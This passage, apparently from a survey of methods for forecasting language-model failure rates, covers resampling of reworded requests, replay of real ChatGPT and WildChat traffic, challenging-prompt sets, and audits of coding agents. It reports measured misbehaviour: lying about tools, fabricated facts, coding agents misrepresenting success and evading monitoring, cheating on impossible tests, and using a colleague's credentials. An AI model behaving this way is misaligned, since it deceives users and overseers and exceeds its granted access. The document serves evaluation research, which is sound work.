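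Rewording a request matters as much as sampling it repeatedly. For each request, Angell and colleagues chose the rewording with the highest estimated risk out of 25 and sampled 100 ordinary replies to it. On a subset of 100 requests, the share with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A typical user's wording would carry less risk than these, but a tester who tried only the original wording would have missed most of the requests that can fail.

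Estimates for individual queries can also predict the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of sampled queries whose chance of a harmful reply is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues pooled 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, estimated F from a random 30%, and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request appeared in both groups and the new queries contained almost no new topics. The formula also can't be used to predict a value higher than any in the sample. That would require an assumption about the tail like the one Jones and colleagues make.

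### When one reply per prompt is enough

For a fixed total number of replies, sampling one reply per prompt usually gives the best estimate of R. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. One reply to each of 10,000 prompts will give about ten failures. With 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no failing prompt, which would make the estimate zero.

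A search has a different problem, because it has to judge individual prompts. If it samples each prompt once, a prompt that fails 20% of the time will look safe four times out of five, and the search may discard it. A single sample can also make a prompt that rarely fails look like a strong find. A search that tries 1,000 prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, but the prompt it reports will fail only about once in 1,000 further attempts. Angell and colleagues suggest sampling repeatedly when prompts are hard to find, or using their estimates to guide the search. At the least, a tester should resample every prompt that a search returns, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for WeirdChat, and publish its f(x).

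### Replaying real conversations

Even with better estimates of f(x), the tester still has to choose the prompts. Replay, the method of Williams and colleagues described earlier, takes them from real traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four models in the GPT-5 series. They then compared predicted failure rates with those observed after release. The data did not include business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, coding agents or conversations with attached files.

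Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and failure type. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues finalized these predictions after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

| Type of failure | Previous model | Predicted | Observed |
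|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some types of failure are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. Overall, replay was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rates as GPT-5.2, and it gave the better prediction for 11 of the 20 types. Replay was more useful when rates changed, giving the better prediction for eight of the 11 types whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

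The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the predicted rate was 21 times too low. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the prompts then came from the same model's deployment, any remaining difference from its observed rate had to come from the replay system, for instance from tools that behaved differently. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in users' prompts from one model to the next contributed fairly little.

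### A comparison with prompts chosen because they fail

The same study includes what may be the closest published test of whether prompts selected for failure predict failure rates in deployment. OpenAI's regular safety tests use a set of challenging prompts, which are real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Like inputs found by backward search, these prompts were selected for the outputs they produced, but users wrote them.

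Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change. In other misses, they predicted a change in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing on challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

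No single conversion factor would turn failure rates on challenging prompts into accurate production rates. For GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing it was zero, though the model failed in 11.4 of every 100,000 production replies. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each category to the results of earlier models, but replay still gave the better estimate in six of nine categories. They don't regard this comparison as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

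### What outsiders can replay

Researchers without access to a company's traffic can replay WildChat conversations, which predict production rates fairly well. Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

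Sheahan and Carroll extended the WildChat test to five OpenAI models and 19 types of failure. They found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Errors were much larger for six types involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools. They put the difference at a factor of about 37, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all misalignment categories. A few extreme cases may explain the discrepancy. Larger errors are unsurprising for these six types because the public chat logs leave out agent traffic.

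Researchers can measure coding agents' failures directly in recorded sessions. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions and reports severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. These rates are per session, whereas OpenAI's are per reply: GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in about 0.26% of ChatGPT replies. At that rate, a session with eight replies would have a 2% chance of containing at least one such case, so two studies can report very different figures for the same behavior. Recorded sessions also cover only models that people already use, so they can't substitute for replay before a release.

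### Audits that begin with real material

Some audits use real material but still let the auditor decide what happens. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent called Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The audits tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on a programming task with an impossible test. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair containing one audit and one real session, it chose the audit 4.6% of the time without these resources and 32.8% with them. The rate of cheating did not change significantly. The comparison used only 50 audits per condition, all from five scenarios the researchers had invented, so the cheating rate in either condition does not estimate how often the model cheats for users.

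Kissane and colleagues also applied the realism test to real conversations, and the judge was most likely to mistake harmful requests from WildChat for tests. Discarding prompts that look unrealistic would therefore remove some of the real traffic most likely to cause failures.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut each real coding session at a natural break, then had an auditor write the next user messages and tool results to steer the session toward a chosen situation. In one scenario, the agent's credentials stop working while a colleague's valid credentials are in a nearby file. A judge took the continuations for real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch.

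Across three models and three scenarios, the rate of unwanted behavior ranged from 1% to 94% and depended mostly on the scenario. Lim and Neo can use these rates to compare models in the same situation. To estimate a deployment failure rate, they would also need to know how often real sessions reach that situation. They can't learn this from the audit because the auditor steers sessions toward the situation.

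### The assumption that searched prompts break

All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues state this outright, and replay relies on recent traffic resembling future traffic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that this kind of tail forecast works better on them. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment. The random split makes the assumption true by design, but it may not hold in a real deployment.

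A backward search breaks the assumption because it selects prompts for their high f(x). In the earlier example, the highest f(x) among 1,000 ordinary prompts was about 0.01%, and the forecast for a million was 6.5%. Suppose a search returns 1,000 prompts, each the worst of 1,000 random draws. The highest f(x) among them will be about 6.5%, since the search has in effect examined a million prompts. A tester who treated these 1,000 prompts as an ordinary sample and applied the tail formula would forecast about 45% for a million user queries.

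In that case the tester could correct the forecast by counting each prompt as 1,000 draws. An optimized suffix has no such number, because the search built it one token at a time instead of sampling it from anything resembling user traffic. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find failures too rare ever to come up, and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the best solution.

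Random samples can mislead too, when a small group of users differs sharply from the rest. Suppose one user in 100,000 pastes a jailbreak that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and the forecast from the ordinary prompts would still be 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. But those 100,000 prompts have a 63% chance of including the jailbreak, which has an f(x) of 50%. Forecasting each group of users separately would help with jailbreaks that already circulate, but less with determined attackers, whose prompts change with the model.
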